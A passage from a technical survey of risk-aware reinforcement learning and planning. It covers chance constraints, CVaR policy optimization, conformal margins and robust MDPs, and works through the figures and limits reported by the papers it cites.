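| Gaussian | 1.40 m | 0.25% |
| Student t with 3 degrees of freedom | 2.15 m | 0.83% |
| Only the mean and variance are known | 10 m | up to 11% |

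The Student t distribution has heavier tails than the Gaussian, so very large errors are more common. If the errors follow a Student t distribution but the planner assumes a Gaussian, the risk of failure at each step more than triples. With independent errors, about 15 percent of runs then fail instead of 5 percent. A designer who checks only the mean and variance of the recorded errors would not notice the difference.

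The last row uses Cantelli's inequality, which says that an error exceeds its mean by at least k standard deviations with a probability of at most 1/(1 + k²). Setting this bound to 0.0025 gives k = 19.97. Some error distributions do need a ten-metre margin, such as that of a sensor that is off by 2.5 centimetres in 399 readings out of 400 and by 10 metres in the remaining one. A robot that needs ten metres on each side cannot use a corridor, and most of that margin is unnecessary if the designer can rule out such a sensor.

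### Sharing out the risk

Equal shares are wasteful when most steps are far from the wall. If only two of the 20 steps pass close to it, the other 18 carry almost no risk and don't need their 0.25 percent. Giving the two close steps 2.5 percent each reduces their margin from 1.40 to 0.98 metres and keeps the total at 5 percent.

Ono and Williams (2008) automated this in *Iterative Risk Allocation*:

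1. Give every step an equal share of the risk, and find the best plan with the resulting margins.
2. Find the steps where the plan stays further away than its margin requires, and take back most of the risk they do not use.
3. Divide the recovered risk among the steps where the plan runs right along its margin, so that those margins shrink.
4. Plan again, and repeat until the plan stops improving.

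The plan cannot get worse from one round to the next, because the old plan still satisfies all the new limits.

When there are obstacles in open space, the planner must also choose which side of them to pass on. With one four-sided obstacle and 20 steps, there are 4^20, or about a trillion, ways to assign a side to each step. Blackmore, Ono and Williams (2011), in *Chance-Constrained Optimal Path Planning with Obstacles*, treat each assignment as a convex problem, which a standard solver can handle. They search the assignments with branch and bound, which discards groups of assignments that provably cannot beat the best plan found so far. Their method assumes linear dynamics and Gaussian errors.

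### Limits on overloads in power grids

Grid operators have to set the output of power stations before they know how much wind there will be. Bienstock, Chertkov and Harnett's *Chance-Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (2014) limits the probability that a transmission line carries more than its rating. With Gaussian forecast errors and a linear model of the grid, the limit again becomes a margin equal to a multiple of the standard deviation. They solved a model of the Polish grid with 2,746 nodes in about 20 seconds on a laptop. However, the limits apply to each line separately, so if 1,000 lines each had a 1 percent chance of overload, ten would be overloaded on average.

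*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) instead limits the probability that a total over the whole run exceeds a threshold. In its simulation of a battery on a standard 14-node test grid, the battery charges, discharges or idles at each step, and the discounted total of line overloads may exceed 0.3 in at most 15 percent of runs.

The method adds the remaining overload allowance to the state, much as the running-reward method did for CVaR. The probability of exceeding the allowance from any state is then the average of the probabilities from the next states, so it can be computed by backward recursion. When the transition probabilities are estimated from samples, the method uses the highest such average over an uncertainty set. It also rounds the allowance down and every overload up. If the set contains the true transition probabilities,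 the computed probability of exceeding the allowance is therefore at least the true one.

A common shortcut uses Markov's inequality, by which the probability that a nonnegative quantity exceeds d is at most its mean divided by d. Keeping the mean overload below 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045 therefore guarantees the 15 percent limit. With the true model, the best policy under this shortcut returns 4.455, only 0.2 percent less than the 4.464 returned by the best policy under the chance constraint.

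The shortcut needed far more data, though. With 5,000 samples for each state-action pair, Lu and Yi's method selected the best admissible policy in all 60 trials. The shortcut, with the same allowance for sampling error, produced no policy at any sample size up to 10,000. Lu and Yi also prove that their method needs close to the fewest samples possible. But they assume a solver that can find the best policy among those that pass the check, and they do not claim that any such solver is fast.

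### Policies that use up their permitted failures

A chance constraint does not specify which runs may fail. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual formulation can make deliberate failure optimal. In its smallest example, an agent can either do nothing or make an attempt. Doing nothing has a cost of 0 and always fails, while an attempt has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. The designer requires success in at least 25 percent of runs. The policy with the lowest expected cost makes the attempt in only half of the runs and succeeds in exactly 25 percent. Always making the attempt would succeed in 50 percent of runs, but would double the expected cost.

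They found the same behaviour in a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target within 15 moves, using as little movement as possible and succeeding in at least 60 percent of runs. On the simplest of four maps, successful runs used 16.38 units of movement on average and failed runs used 0.96. In most of the failures, the vehicle had hardly left its starting point. This may be acceptable for a delivery robot that can try again the next day, but Schmid and colleagues point out that an airline does not benefit from the fuel saved when an aircraft crashes.

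Their remedy is to minimize the cost of successful runs only. Failures then happen during risky manoeuvres close to obstacles, which shorten the route for the runs that succeed. Successful runs used 14.31 units instead of 16.23 on a map with a narrow gap, and 7.04 instead of 9.21 on a more cluttered map.

Those figures come from dynamic programming on a grid. Schmid and colleagues also trained neural networks on the new objective with soft actor-critic, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. On three of the four maps, the trained policies used more movement in successful runs than the dynamic programming policies for the same objective. They also used slightly to clearly more than the standard policy that the new objective was meant to improve on. On the map with the gap, the network never learned to use the gap. Training took between 91 and 132 minutes, while dynamic programming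 took less than two minutes for each setting of the penalty.

The reported average costs imply success rates of about 57 to 62 percent for the dynamic programming policies and 63 to 66 percent for the neural networks. The required rate was 60 percent, so the networks were a little too cautious and some of the dynamic programming policies fell slightly short. With 1,000 simulated runs per policy, chance alone can shift each rate by about three points.

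### What most deep reinforcement learning limits

Most deep reinforcement learning methods with safety constraints limit the expected cost of a run, where the designer assigns a cost to each unsafe event. Lu and Yi explain that this is convenient because the expected total cost, like the expected reward, is a sum over steps, so the same algorithms can estimate both.

A limit on expected cost permits rare disasters. Suppose each run has 1,000 steps, every unsafe step costs 1, and the limit is 25. One policy has exactly 25 unsafe steps in every run. Another has none in 95 percent of runs and 500 in the other 5 percent. Both have an expected cost of 25, so both meet the limit. A rule that at most 1 percent of runs may have more than 100 unsafe steps would exclude the second policy. The designer could use Markov's inequality to enforce that rule through expected cost, but would have to lower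 the limit from 25 to 1, which would exclude the first policy too.

The expected total cost of a run equals the probability of failing at least once if the first failure has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0. The state then needs one extra yes-or-no entry to record whether the agent has already failed.

This equality no longer holds under discounting, because with a discount factor of 0.99 a failure at step 300 counts as only about 0.05 instead of 1. Learning is also slow because failures are rare. If the limit is 0.1 percent, a policy that meets it fails at most about once in 1,000 runs, so a batch of a few hundred runs will usually contain no failures.

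### Three ways to train under a cost limit

Lagrangian training puts a price on the cost and adjusts the price as it goes:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its average cost.
2. Change the price, called the multiplier, by a small constant times (average cost − limit), without letting it fall below zero.
3. Improve the policy for a while on the reward minus the multiplier times the cost.
4. Repeat until the average cost settles near the limit.

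During training, the policy can exceed the limit by any amount. A small change in the multiplier can also have a large effect. Schmid and colleagues use the same idea with a multiplier that rewards success. On their map with the narrow gap, raising the multiplier from 16 to 20 increased the success rate from 47 to 96 percent because the policy switched from the gap to the longer route.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) designed *Constrained Policy Optimization* to keep the policy within the limit throughout training. Each update is the small change to the policy with the highest predicted reward among those predicted to stay within the limit. If the current policy already exceeds the limit, the update only reduces the excess.

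Their theory bounds how far one update can overshoot the limit on discounted cost:

excess ≤ the square root of (2 × step size) × discount × ε / (1 − discount)².

ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from following the new policy instead of the old one for a single step. With a step size of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 1,400 × ε. If the cost per step is at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is useful only when ε is below about 0.07.

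*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced the Safety Gym benchmark and used it to compare the two approaches. Simulated robots had to reach goals, press buttons and push boxes while avoiding hazards, with a limit of 25 on the expected cost per run. The Lagrangian versions of two standard algorithms roughly kept to the limit but gave up much of the reward. Constrained policy optimization earned more reward but exceeded the limit, which Ray and colleagues attributed to errors in its approximations. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest. It measured average cost, so a policy that caused rare disasters could still have met the limit.

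The third approach limits the CVaR of the cost. In *WCSAC*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) train a safety critic, a network that predicts both the mean and the variance of a run's cost. They treat the cost as Gaussian, as in the STEP planner, so its CVaR is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. They then apply Lagrangian training to that estimate. A limit on the CVaR of the costliest 5 percent of runs is stricter than a 5 percent chance constraint, so a policy whose true CVaR is within the limit also satisfies the chance constraint.

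The Gaussian assumption is least accurate for policies that fail rarely but severely, which are the ones that most need the constraint. For the policy with 500 unsafe steps in 5 percent of its runs, the mean is 25 and the standard deviation is 109. The formula therefore gives a CVaR of about 250, but the true value is 500. A later version of the method learns the quantiles of the cost instead of assuming a Gaussian, but it still needs enough bad runs to learn from.

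### A chance-constrained flight to Mars

A program can also limit a quantile of the outcomes directly. *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Chaudhary, Armellin and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated spacecraft flying from Earth to Mars. A conventional optimizer first computes a fuel-efficient route without accounting for uncertainty. A neural network then learns to correct each engine burn when the spacecraft is off course.

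Each training run simulates 512 copies of the spacecraft with different starting errors. To enforce the limits on the size of each burn and on the distance from Mars at arrival, the program sorts the copies from best to worst and imposes a penalty if the copy at the 95th percentile violates the limit. A third requirement limits the spread of positions and velocities at arrival, which the program computes from all 512 copies. The method needs a simulator that can sample from the error distribution, but no formula for that distribution. However, 512 copies give only a rough estimate of the percentile, so the true share of runs beyond it can easily be anywhere between 3 and 7 percent.

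Chaudhary and colleagues tested the trained policy on 100,000 new simulated flights. They allowed 5 percent of flights to miss the region where Mars's gravity dominates, which has a radius of about 577,000 kilometres. No flight missed it, and the worst arrived 397,000 kilometres from the planet. At the 95th percentile, the engine burns added up to 12.66 kilometres per second, 5.5 percent less than with an earlier method based on conventional optimization.

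This is good evidence that a learned policy can stay within a failure limit when the simulator is accurate. It also suggests that the policy took less risk than the limit allowed, so a better one might need less fuel. The limit on burn size is weaker than it looks, because the 5 percent applies to each burn separately. That limit alone would allow an oversized burn in most flights, although the tested policy stayed well below the limit.

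Training included no random disturbances during the flight. The test flights did, and Chaudhary and colleagues then increased these disturbances step by step:

| Disturbance, as a multiple of the expected level | Flights that reach Mars | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | All |
| 15 | 100% | All |
| 29.7 | 100% | Arrival spread too wide |
| 48.9 | 94.9% | Arrival spread too wide, too many misses |
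| 60 | 61.4% | Arrival spread too wide, too many misses |

No flight missed Mars when the disturbance was up to 30 times the expected level. At higher levels, increasing the disturbance by less than a quarter raised the failure rate from 5 to 39 percent. A designer who stopped testing at 30 times the expected level would not have seen this rise.

In a second task, a rocket lands under its own thrust and must stay inside a cone above the landing site. Handling uncertain starting conditions took an average of only 28 kilograms of propellant on top of 4,894. However, the cone requirement applies to the average path of the 512 copies, so meeting it does not limit how many individual rockets leave the cone. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a percentile limit on individual paths for stricter missions.

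### Margins from recorded errors

The robot at the wall needed to know the shape of its error distribution. Natraj and colleagues avoid this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a margin from the ranking of past errors. Their robot has an approximate model of its own motion, and the procedure measures how far the model goes wrong:

1. Draw 100 practice problems at random, each with its own obstacles, start and goal.
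2. Solve each one with the approximate model and carry out the plan on the real system. Record the largest distance between the predicted and actual state at any time during the run.
3. Sort the 100 distances. For a success probability of 90 percent, the margin is the 91st.
4. In a new problem, enlarge every obstacle and shrink the goal by this margin, then plan with the approximate model as usual.

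The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new problem comes from the same source as the 100 practice problems, its distance is equally likely to have any of the 101 possible ranks. The probability that it is no larger than the 91st smallest recorded distance is therefore at least 91/101, or 90.1 percent. This holds for any distribution of the distances. The planner also doesn't need the union bound, because each distance is the largest over a whole run. The number of practice problems required is roughly inversely proportional to the failure limit. With 100 problems, the guarantee can be at most 99 percent, and a failure limit of 0.1 percent requires at least 999.

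Natraj and colleagues tested the method in simulation on 100 new problems, with a quadrotor whose approximate model was a neural network. The quadrotor completed about 55 percent of its tasks without a margin, about 80 percent with the margin for a 30 percent guarantee, and all of them with the margin for a 90 percent guarantee.

The gap between 30 and 80 percent shows that the setting limits the actual failure rate only loosely and does not predict it. The same margin applies to the whole run, including the early steps, when the robot has had little time to drift. Even when the robot strays beyond its margin, it usually hits nothing.

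The 90 percent is also an average over problems. A robot that succeeds in 95 percent of easy problems and 45 percent of hard ones satisfies the guarantee if one problem in ten is hard. The completion rates count only problems for which the planner found a route after enlarging the obstacles. If the planner finds no route in 20 percent of problems, and the robot fails in 10 percent of all problems, always while carrying out a plan, then 12.5 percent of the plans it carries out fail.

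The proof also assumes that step 2 covers every plan that succeeds under the approximate model. The tests used ten plans per problem, so a new plan can deviate further than any the procedure measured.

### Constraints when the dynamics are uncertain

A policy that meets a limit in the simulator can break it in use because the transition probabilities differ. Robust constrained learning therefore requires the policy to meet the limit under every model in an uncertainty set. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that Lagrangian training can fail at this task even with perfect computation.

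Their counterexample has two states. As an illustration, let a machine earn 1 in every step that it works. In any such step it can also request an inspection, which takes place in the next step and earns nothing. Each request succeeds with a fixed probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and the discount factor is 0.5. The limit requires a discounted total of at least 0.1 inspections in the worst case. (Ma and colleagues set this figure to 1, which no policy in the example can reach.)

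The best policy that acts the same way in every working step requests an inspection 42 percent of the time, which guarantees a return of 1.727. Lagrangian training adds a bonus for each inspection to try to find this policy. But the best policy never requests an inspection if the bonus is below 2.45 and always requests one if it is above. Because no bonus makes 42 percent the best choice, training can swing between never inspecting, which breaks the limit, and always inspecting, which guarantees a return of only 1.455.

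This problem disappears when the success probability is known, because all request rates are then equally good at the critical bonus. In the example, it also disappears if the machine is allowed to pick one of the two extreme policies at random at the start of each run and keep to it. Choosing to always request with probability 0.45, and to never request otherwise, meets the limit and guarantees 1.755. Ma and colleagues mention a 2024 proof that the Lagrangian approach is sound for a class of policies other than the usual one, so the failure depends on which policies the designer allows.

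Their own algorithm uses no multiplier. If the policy breaks a limit in the worst case, the next update only reduces that violation. If the policy meets all the limits but its worst-case return has dropped below the best so far, the next update improves the return. Otherwise, the algorithm saves the policy and raises the target.

The robust method was trained on a small grid where every move succeeded, then tested where moves could slip. Each collision had a cost of 1, and the worst-case expected cost was limited to 0.2. For short runs, this also keeps the probability of any collision to roughly 20 percent. The robust method learned a longer route that stayed safe when moves could slip. A version without the uncertainty set learned the shortest route, which can break the limit when the robot slips.

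The algorithm's guarantee includes an error term that more training does not remove. This term grows with the size of the uncertainty set, so the guarantee is weakest for designers who know least about the dynamics. Ma and colleagues omitted the term from the first version of their paper and added it after a public discussion exposed the mistake.

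## Training deep agents on their worst outcomes

Constrained training keeps the average reward as its goal and limits failures or the harm they cause. Maximizing CVaR targets the worst runs directly, but the exact methods need a list of every state, so they can't be used to play games from screen images or control robot arms. Researchers have applied CVaR to larger problems in two ways. One uses simulated runs to estimate how a small change to the policy would change its CVaR. The other learns the whole distribution of returns and chooses actions based on its lower end.

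### A gradient computed from the bad runs

A policy gradient method simulates a batch of runs, estimates which small change to the policy's parameters would raise the objective, makes that change and repeats. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, worked out the right direction of change for CVaR:

gradient of CVaR = the mean, over the worst fraction alpha of runs, of [ (return − VaR) × the gradient of the log-probability of the run's actions ].

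They differentiated the tail average itself. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives a shorter derivation:

1. CVaR is the maximum over w of w − (1/alpha) × the mean shortfall of the return below w, and the best w is the VaR.
2. At a maximum, a tiny change in w makes no difference, so w can stay fixed at the VaR while the policy changes slightly.
3. The mean shortfall is an ordinary average over runs. Its gradient is the average of each run's shortfall times the gradient of the run's log-probability. Runs above the VaR have no shortfall and drop out.
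4. A run's log-probability is a sum of terms for the policy's actions and terms for the environment's transitions. The policy's parameters affect only the action terms, so the program doesn't need to know the transition probabilities.

If the VaR is 20, a run that returned 5 has a weight of −15 and a run that returned 18 has a weight of −2. The update makes the actions in both runs less likely, especially those in the worse run. In an ordinary policy gradient, the programmer can subtract any constant from the returns without biasing the result, but for CVaR the constant has to be the VaR. Without this subtraction, the two weights would be 5 and 18, and the update would make the actions in the bad runs more likely.

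This method needs a lot of data because it learns only from the tail of each batch. At alpha = 0.01, a batch of 1,000 runs leaves 10 in the tail. The program estimates the VaR as the tenth-worst return, so that run has a weight of zero and the other nine determine the update. To get 1,000 runs in the tail, the program would have to simulate 100,000.

The estimated VaR is also slightly biased, which biases the gradient. Tamar and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of runs, and that training converges to a local optimum if the batches keep growing. Slow growth is enough, such as (log i)^4 runs at update i, which is about 2,300 runs at the thousandth update.

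They tested the method on Tetris, with a limit of 1,000 steps per game and a score of 1, 4, 8 or 16 for clearing one to four lines at once. Waiting to clear several lines together earns more points but lets the stack grow dangerously high. With alpha = 0.05 and 1,000 games per update, the CVaR policy sacrificed some average score to do better in the worst 5% of games. It also avoided creating deep wells, which are narrow gaps that help only if the right piece arrives. The policy was a weighted combination of hand-made board features, not a neural network.

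At alpha = 0.01 with 200 games per update, only two games fall in the tail, and one of them has a weight of zero. Importance sampling made training converge more than twice as fast. It simulates from a different distribution, typically one that makes bad runs more common, and reweights each run to correct for the difference.

### Learning the quantiles of the return

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the distribution of returns for each action, not just the mean. In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) built a network that takes a game screen and a quantile level between 0 and 1, and outputs the return at that quantile for every action. At level 0.1, the output for an action should be the return that the agent falls short of one time in ten.

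The training loss achieves this by penalizing overestimates and underestimates differently. At level 0.1, it penalizes a prediction that is too high nine times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, so the prediction settles where a tenth of the outcomes lie below it. Each outcome is an estimate, calculated by adding the reward just received to a discounted quantile, at another random level, of the return from the next state.

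To choose an action by the mean, the program draws quantile levels between 0 and 1 and averages the network's outputs for each action. Choosing by CVaR only requires drawing the levels between 0 and alpha instead. The method trains the network on every step of every run, but the accuracy of its lowest quantiles depends on the agent's experience of bad outcomes.

Dabney and colleagues tested several attitudes to risk on six Atari games. CVaR at alpha = 0.1 gave much higher scores than the ordinary mean on Asterix and Assault, and somewhat lower ones on Q*bert and Space Invaders. A risk-seeking version did clearly worse than the mean on three of the six games. Dabney and colleagues suggest that caution may keep the player alive longer, which earns more points in many games.

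These scores are averages, so they show that caution sometimes helps an agent learn to play well on average, but not whether its worst games improved. The paper's best-known result, a median of 218 percent of human performance over 57 Atari games, comes from the version that chooses actions by their mean return.

### CVaR applied afresh in each state

This agent's objective is also a problem, because it applies CVaR at the same alpha in every state to the distribution of future return. As the cart example showed, a planner that recomputes CVaR in every state can abandon the plan with the best static CVaR. The cart's policy was at least optimal for iterated CVaR, but in some other problems the resulting policy is optimal for neither static nor iterated CVaR.

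An example adapted from Gagne and Dayan shows this at alpha = 0.1. The agent can decline at the start and receive 0, or set out. If it sets out, it gains 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise must choose between two gambles. In the bigger gamble, it loses 2 with probability 0.1 and otherwise gains 1. In the milder one, it loses 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise gains 0.5.

The runs that reach the second choice make up the worst tenth, so the static CVaR of setting out is the average outcome of the gamble chosen there.

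| Plan | Static CVaR | Iterated CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | 0 | 0 |
| Set out, then take the bigger gamble | 0.7 | −2 |
| Set out, then take the milder gamble | 0.35 | −1 |

At the second choice, the agent prefers the milder gamble, since −1 is better than −2. At the start, it anticipates this choice, compares 0.35 with 0 and proceeds. The resulting policy maximizes neither static CVaR, which favours the bigger gamble, nor iterated CVaR, which favours declining at the start. More training does not help, because the agent already has the exact distributions.

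Lim and Malik proposed a modification for static CVaR in 2022. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) cites a later comparison in which the modification performed poorly against policy gradients. Policy gradients do not have this particular fault because they score whole runs. They can still miss the best policy if the network's input includes only the current state and not the reward so far, as in the Tetris experiment.

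### Flat tails and ignored successes

Having few usable runs means that training needs more samples, but the CVaR gradient can also be zero. Suppose an agent in a maze receives a reward of −1 per step and a run ends after at most 100 steps. Early in training, 97 percent of runs time out and return exactly −100, and 3 percent find the exit. At alpha = 0.05, the VaR is −100 and every run in the tail returned −100, so every weight is zero. The policy does not change, and larger batches with the same mix of returns would not change it.

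The runs that found the exit contain the information the agent needs, but the method discards them because their returns are high. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Chow and colleagues, 2022) calls this "blindness to success". It slows learning even when the tail is not flat, because high returns can come from better actions as well as from luck, and the method cannot learn from better actions in runs it discards.

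Greenberg and colleagues' method, CeSoR, first trains for the average over all runs, then gradually lowers alpha to its target, so that the agent learns to succeed first. It also trains on dangerous conditions more often than they would normally occur. If a guard appears in a fifth of the runs through a maze, for instance, the program can make the guard appear more often and give those runs less weight to compensate. They report higher CVaR than a risk-averse baseline, from fewer samples, in several domains.

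The biased sampling needs at least partial control over the training conditions, which is possible in a simulator but usually not in the real world. Mead and colleagues object to the gradual start because, if the best average policy and the best CVaR policy are very different, the agent may settle into the first and never leave it. They also made the guarded maze harder. The earlier version stopped penalizing time after 32 steps, so an agent that wandered without ever reaching the goal had a better CVaR than one that took the short route past the guard. This made training less likely to get stuck on the short route.

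### Capping the good runs

Return Capping keeps every run but replaces any return above a cap C with C. The agent then maximizes the mean of the capped returns. If C is the VaR of the policy with the best CVaR, any policy that maximizes this mean also has the best CVaR.

The reason comes from Bäuerle and Ott's method, which looks for the policy with the smallest mean shortfall below a fixed threshold w. A return capped at w equals w minus its shortfall, so minimizing the mean shortfall is the same as maximizing the mean capped return. In the cart example with the uncertain first payment, the right cap is 10, and the best policy averages 9.8 after capping, against 9.4 or less for the others. But any cap between about 6.7 and 11.7 selects the same policy. A lower cap selects slow in both cases, and a higher one selects fast in both.

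In practice nobody knows the right cap in advance, so the program estimates it during training:

1. Start with the cap at a chosen minimum.
2. Simulate a batch of runs and cap their returns.
3. Update the policy with PPO, a standard policy gradient algorithm that restricts how far each update can move the policy.
4. Move the cap part of the way towards the batch's VaR, but never below the minimum. Repeat from step 2.

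The minimum is meant to prevent flat tails. Setting it slightly above the return of an agent that does nothing ensures that a run that achieves something always scores better than one that doesn't.

Mead and colleagues compared the method with the original CVaR gradient and with a stronger baseline of their own, which applies PPO to only the worst runs.

| Task | Alpha | Return Capping | PPO on the worst runs | Original CVaR gradient |
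|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting game | 0.2 | Best CVaR | Lower CVaR | Ends up betting almost nothing |
| Choosing roads | 0.05 | Reaches the goal | Equally good in 6 of 8 trainings, never reaches the goal in 2 | Much slower |
| Guarded maze, continuous | 0.05 | Safe route in 6 of 6 trainings | Safe route in 2 of 6, no route to the goal in 3 | No route to the goal in 6 of 6 |
| Guarded maze, grid | 0.2 | Safe route, in about half the steps | Safe route | – |
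| Lunar Lander | 0.2 | Lands well on the safe side | Lands on the safe side but overcautiously | Never learns to land |

The betting game shows how much maximizing the mean can differ from maximizing CVaR. The agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80 percent chance of winning. Betting everything each time gives the highest mean profit, about 252 tokens, but loses all 16 tokens in 74 percent of games. Betting nothing has a CVaR of 0. The best CVaR policy does considerably better, with a VaR of 16.

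The test used a version of Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, in which touching down on the right earned a random bonus averaging 70 points, with a standard deviation of 100. The worst fifth of a normal distribution averages 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, so the worst fifth of these bonuses averages about −70 points. A cautious agent should therefore land on the left.

The method's weak point is the minimum cap. In the continuous maze, the theoretically correct minimum was −3.7, but using it tended to produce the short, risky route, while a minimum of −151 produced the safe one. Mead and colleagues suggest that a low minimum leaves the agent indifferent to the length of its route, which gives it time to discover the safe detour. In Lunar Lander, however, the low minimum did not work reliably, so they used the CVaR of the best average policy, which they could find only by first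 training that policy for another 400,000 steps. The proof that the right cap gives the right policy is therefore little help in choosing a cap that a network will learn from.

### Adding a gradient for the quantiles

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use the fact that CVaR is the average of the VaRs at all levels between 0 and alpha. Unlike static CVaR, VaR has a correct recursion for finding the best policy, so a program can learn about it from single steps and use all its data. They therefore maximize a weighted sum of two expressions:

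(1 − ω) × CVaR + ω × the average VaR over levels from 0 to alpha.

The two expressions have the same value, so the weight ω does not change the goal. It changes how the program estimates the gradient. For the VaR part, a second network learns the quantiles of the future return in each state, and the program follows one level through each run:

1. Draw a starting level between 0 and alpha, and look up the return at that quantile. This is the target.
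2. After each step, subtract the reward from the target and adjust for discounting.
3. In the next state, find the lowest level whose quantile reaches the remaining target, and continue from there.
4. Score each action by whether what followed it came out above or below the tracked quantile, and make the actions with good scores more likely.

Suppose the cart has a target of 10. After a reward of 5, it needs 5 more. Going slow guarantees that, so the level drops to 0. After a missed reward, it still needs 10. Going fast yields 10 nine times out of ten, so the level is 0.1. The program learns from good runs as well as bad ones, which addresses blindness to success.

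The policy network takes only the state as input, not the level or the reward so far. In the cart example, it could therefore reach a CVaR of at most 6, not 8, unless the designer added the running total to the state. Luo and Delage chose this simpler policy because the full version is hard to learn reliably with neural networks. It is not known whether the VaR part converges from an arbitrary starting point. Shrinking ω to zero during training restores the convergence guarantee of the plain CVaR gradient.

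They tested the methods on three simulated tasks, training each method ten times with only 20 runs per update, leaving two to four runs in the tail. In a grid maze at alpha = 0.1, the plain CVaR gradient learned nothing useful. Return Capping earned high returns but did not always find the safe route, while the new method found it quickly and consistently. In Lunar Lander at alpha = 0.2, only the new method landed on the safe side almost every time. In the third task, balancing a pendulum on a moving cart, the new method earned a high return while avoiding a region with noisy rewards. The plain gradient also avoided that region but learned slowly.

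The improvement over the plain gradient is convincing on these tasks, but the comparison with Return Capping is less convincing. In the maze, Luo and Delage apparently gave Return Capping the theoretically correct cap, which Mead and colleagues had found to work badly in mazes. They also left out PPO's limit on update size to make the comparison between methods fair.

Two of the three tasks are also easier than they look, because they test whether an agent detects risk but not whether it accepts a lower average return to avoid it. In this version of Lunar Lander, the noisy bonus on the right averages zero, so landing on the left does not lower the average return. Mead and colleagues had criticized this design, and added the 70 points, because one policy can have both the best mean and the best CVaR. The pendulum's noise also averages zero. An agent that balances for all 300 steps earns 300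 on average in either region, but its return varies only in the noisy one, where it earns about 58 in its worst fifth of runs.

### Learning from recordings alone

Offline learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded runs, which is useful where trial and error would be dangerous. A thousand recordings contain only ten runs in the worst 1%, and offline learning makes this shortage harder to fix because the program cannot simulate more runs or make dangerous conditions more common.

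A policy gradient also needs runs from the current policy. Runs recorded under another policy can be used only if each is weighted by the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities, multiplied across its steps. If that ratio is 1.1 at each of 100 steps, a single run has a weight of nearly 14,000. Distributional learning suits recorded data better because it learns from single steps, but its estimates of the lower quantiles are unreliable for actions that the recordings rarely contain.

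MIX, a 2024 method that Luo developed with other colleagues, uses stored data for part of its training. It combines a risk-neutral policy, trained offline, with a risk-averse one trained on fresh runs. In the pendulum task, it learned faster than the plain CVaR gradient but more slowly than the other methods. Luo and Delage found it sensitive to its settings.

### Small tasks and unchanged simulators

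The experiments that measure the tail are small. Mead and colleagues trained for about 100,000 steps in the grid maze and 1.5 million in Lunar Lander, their most complex task, so the evidence that the CVaR gradient improves the tail comes from toy problems. Dabney and colleagues trained their quantile network at a much larger scale, on up to 200 million frames per Atari game with a convolutional network that reads the screen, but they reported only average scores, so their Atari results don't show whether the method improves the tail.

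None of these experiments involved a physical machine. Of the work Mead and colleagues cite, a 2024 study by Schneider and coauthors comes closest. It used distributional learning with iterated CVaR to train risk-aware walking for four-legged robots.

The agents also faced the same simulated conditions in testing as in training, so their results cannot show whether the gains in the tail survive a change in the dynamics. Chow and colleagues' equivalence theorem still gives a lower bound on the mean return under some changes, since it holds for any fixed policy, including a neural network. If the worst fifth of an agent's runs average 200, its mean return is at least 200 under any model that makes no run more than five times as likely as in the simulation.

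But a factor of five is very little for a long run. Spread evenly over 500 steps, it allows each transition to become about 0.3 percent more likely. A weaker engine or a steady wind affects every step, and if it made each transition along some 500-step path 1 percent more likely, the path would be about 145 times as likely.

Ni and Lai extend the theory to uncertainty budgets that differ by state and action, and propose a value iteration algorithm that tracks the risk level. When every budget is 1, their recursion reduces to the one from 2015, so Hau and colleagues' counterexample applies to it too. The algorithm also works on explicit lists of states rather than with deep networks. The closest case to a test of a CVaR policy on altered dynamics is still Chow and colleagues' grid with shifted obstacles.

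## Training deep agents against uncertain dynamics

A robot trained in simulation meets different friction, masses and delays in the real world, and robust MDPs address this problem. The exact methods for solving them need a list of states, so researchers who moved to neural networks kept only parts of the robust objective and lost the guarantees that depended on the rest.

### Replacing the table with fitted values

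Tamar, Mannor and Xu took an early step in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs using Function Approximation* (2014). They replaced the table of values with a weighted sum of features, such as the stock price and the time left in the option-pricing problems they used as a test. Each round of their method applies the robust Bellman equation at sampled states, then fits the weights to the results by least squares.

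The robust update shrinks the largest error, but the fit minimizes the average squared error and can increase the largest one again, so alternating the two steps may never converge. Tamar, Mannor and Xu prove that it converges if the discount factor times any probability the adversary can choose is at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of the same probability in the process that generated the data. With a discount factor of 0.99 and data from the nominal model under the same policy, this condition lets the adversary raise a probability by only about 1 percent of its value, such as a breakdown rate from 0.1 to about 0.101.

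The method keeps the whole robust objective, but the proof covers almost no model error when the planner looks far ahead. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, because their features change during training.

### Training on the worst simulated models

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran et al., 2016) trains agents against the worst fraction of models instead of the single worst model. The designer supplies a simulator and a probability distribution over its uncertain settings, such as the mass of a robot's torso.

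1. Draw a batch of settings, 100 for example, and run the current policy once with each.
2. Keep the tenth of the runs with the lowest returns.
3. Update the policy with a standard policy gradient step on those runs alone.
4. Repeat with new draws.

This is close to the CVaR gradient, except that the model now varies from run to run too. EPOpt can also update the distribution of settings when data from the real system arrive.

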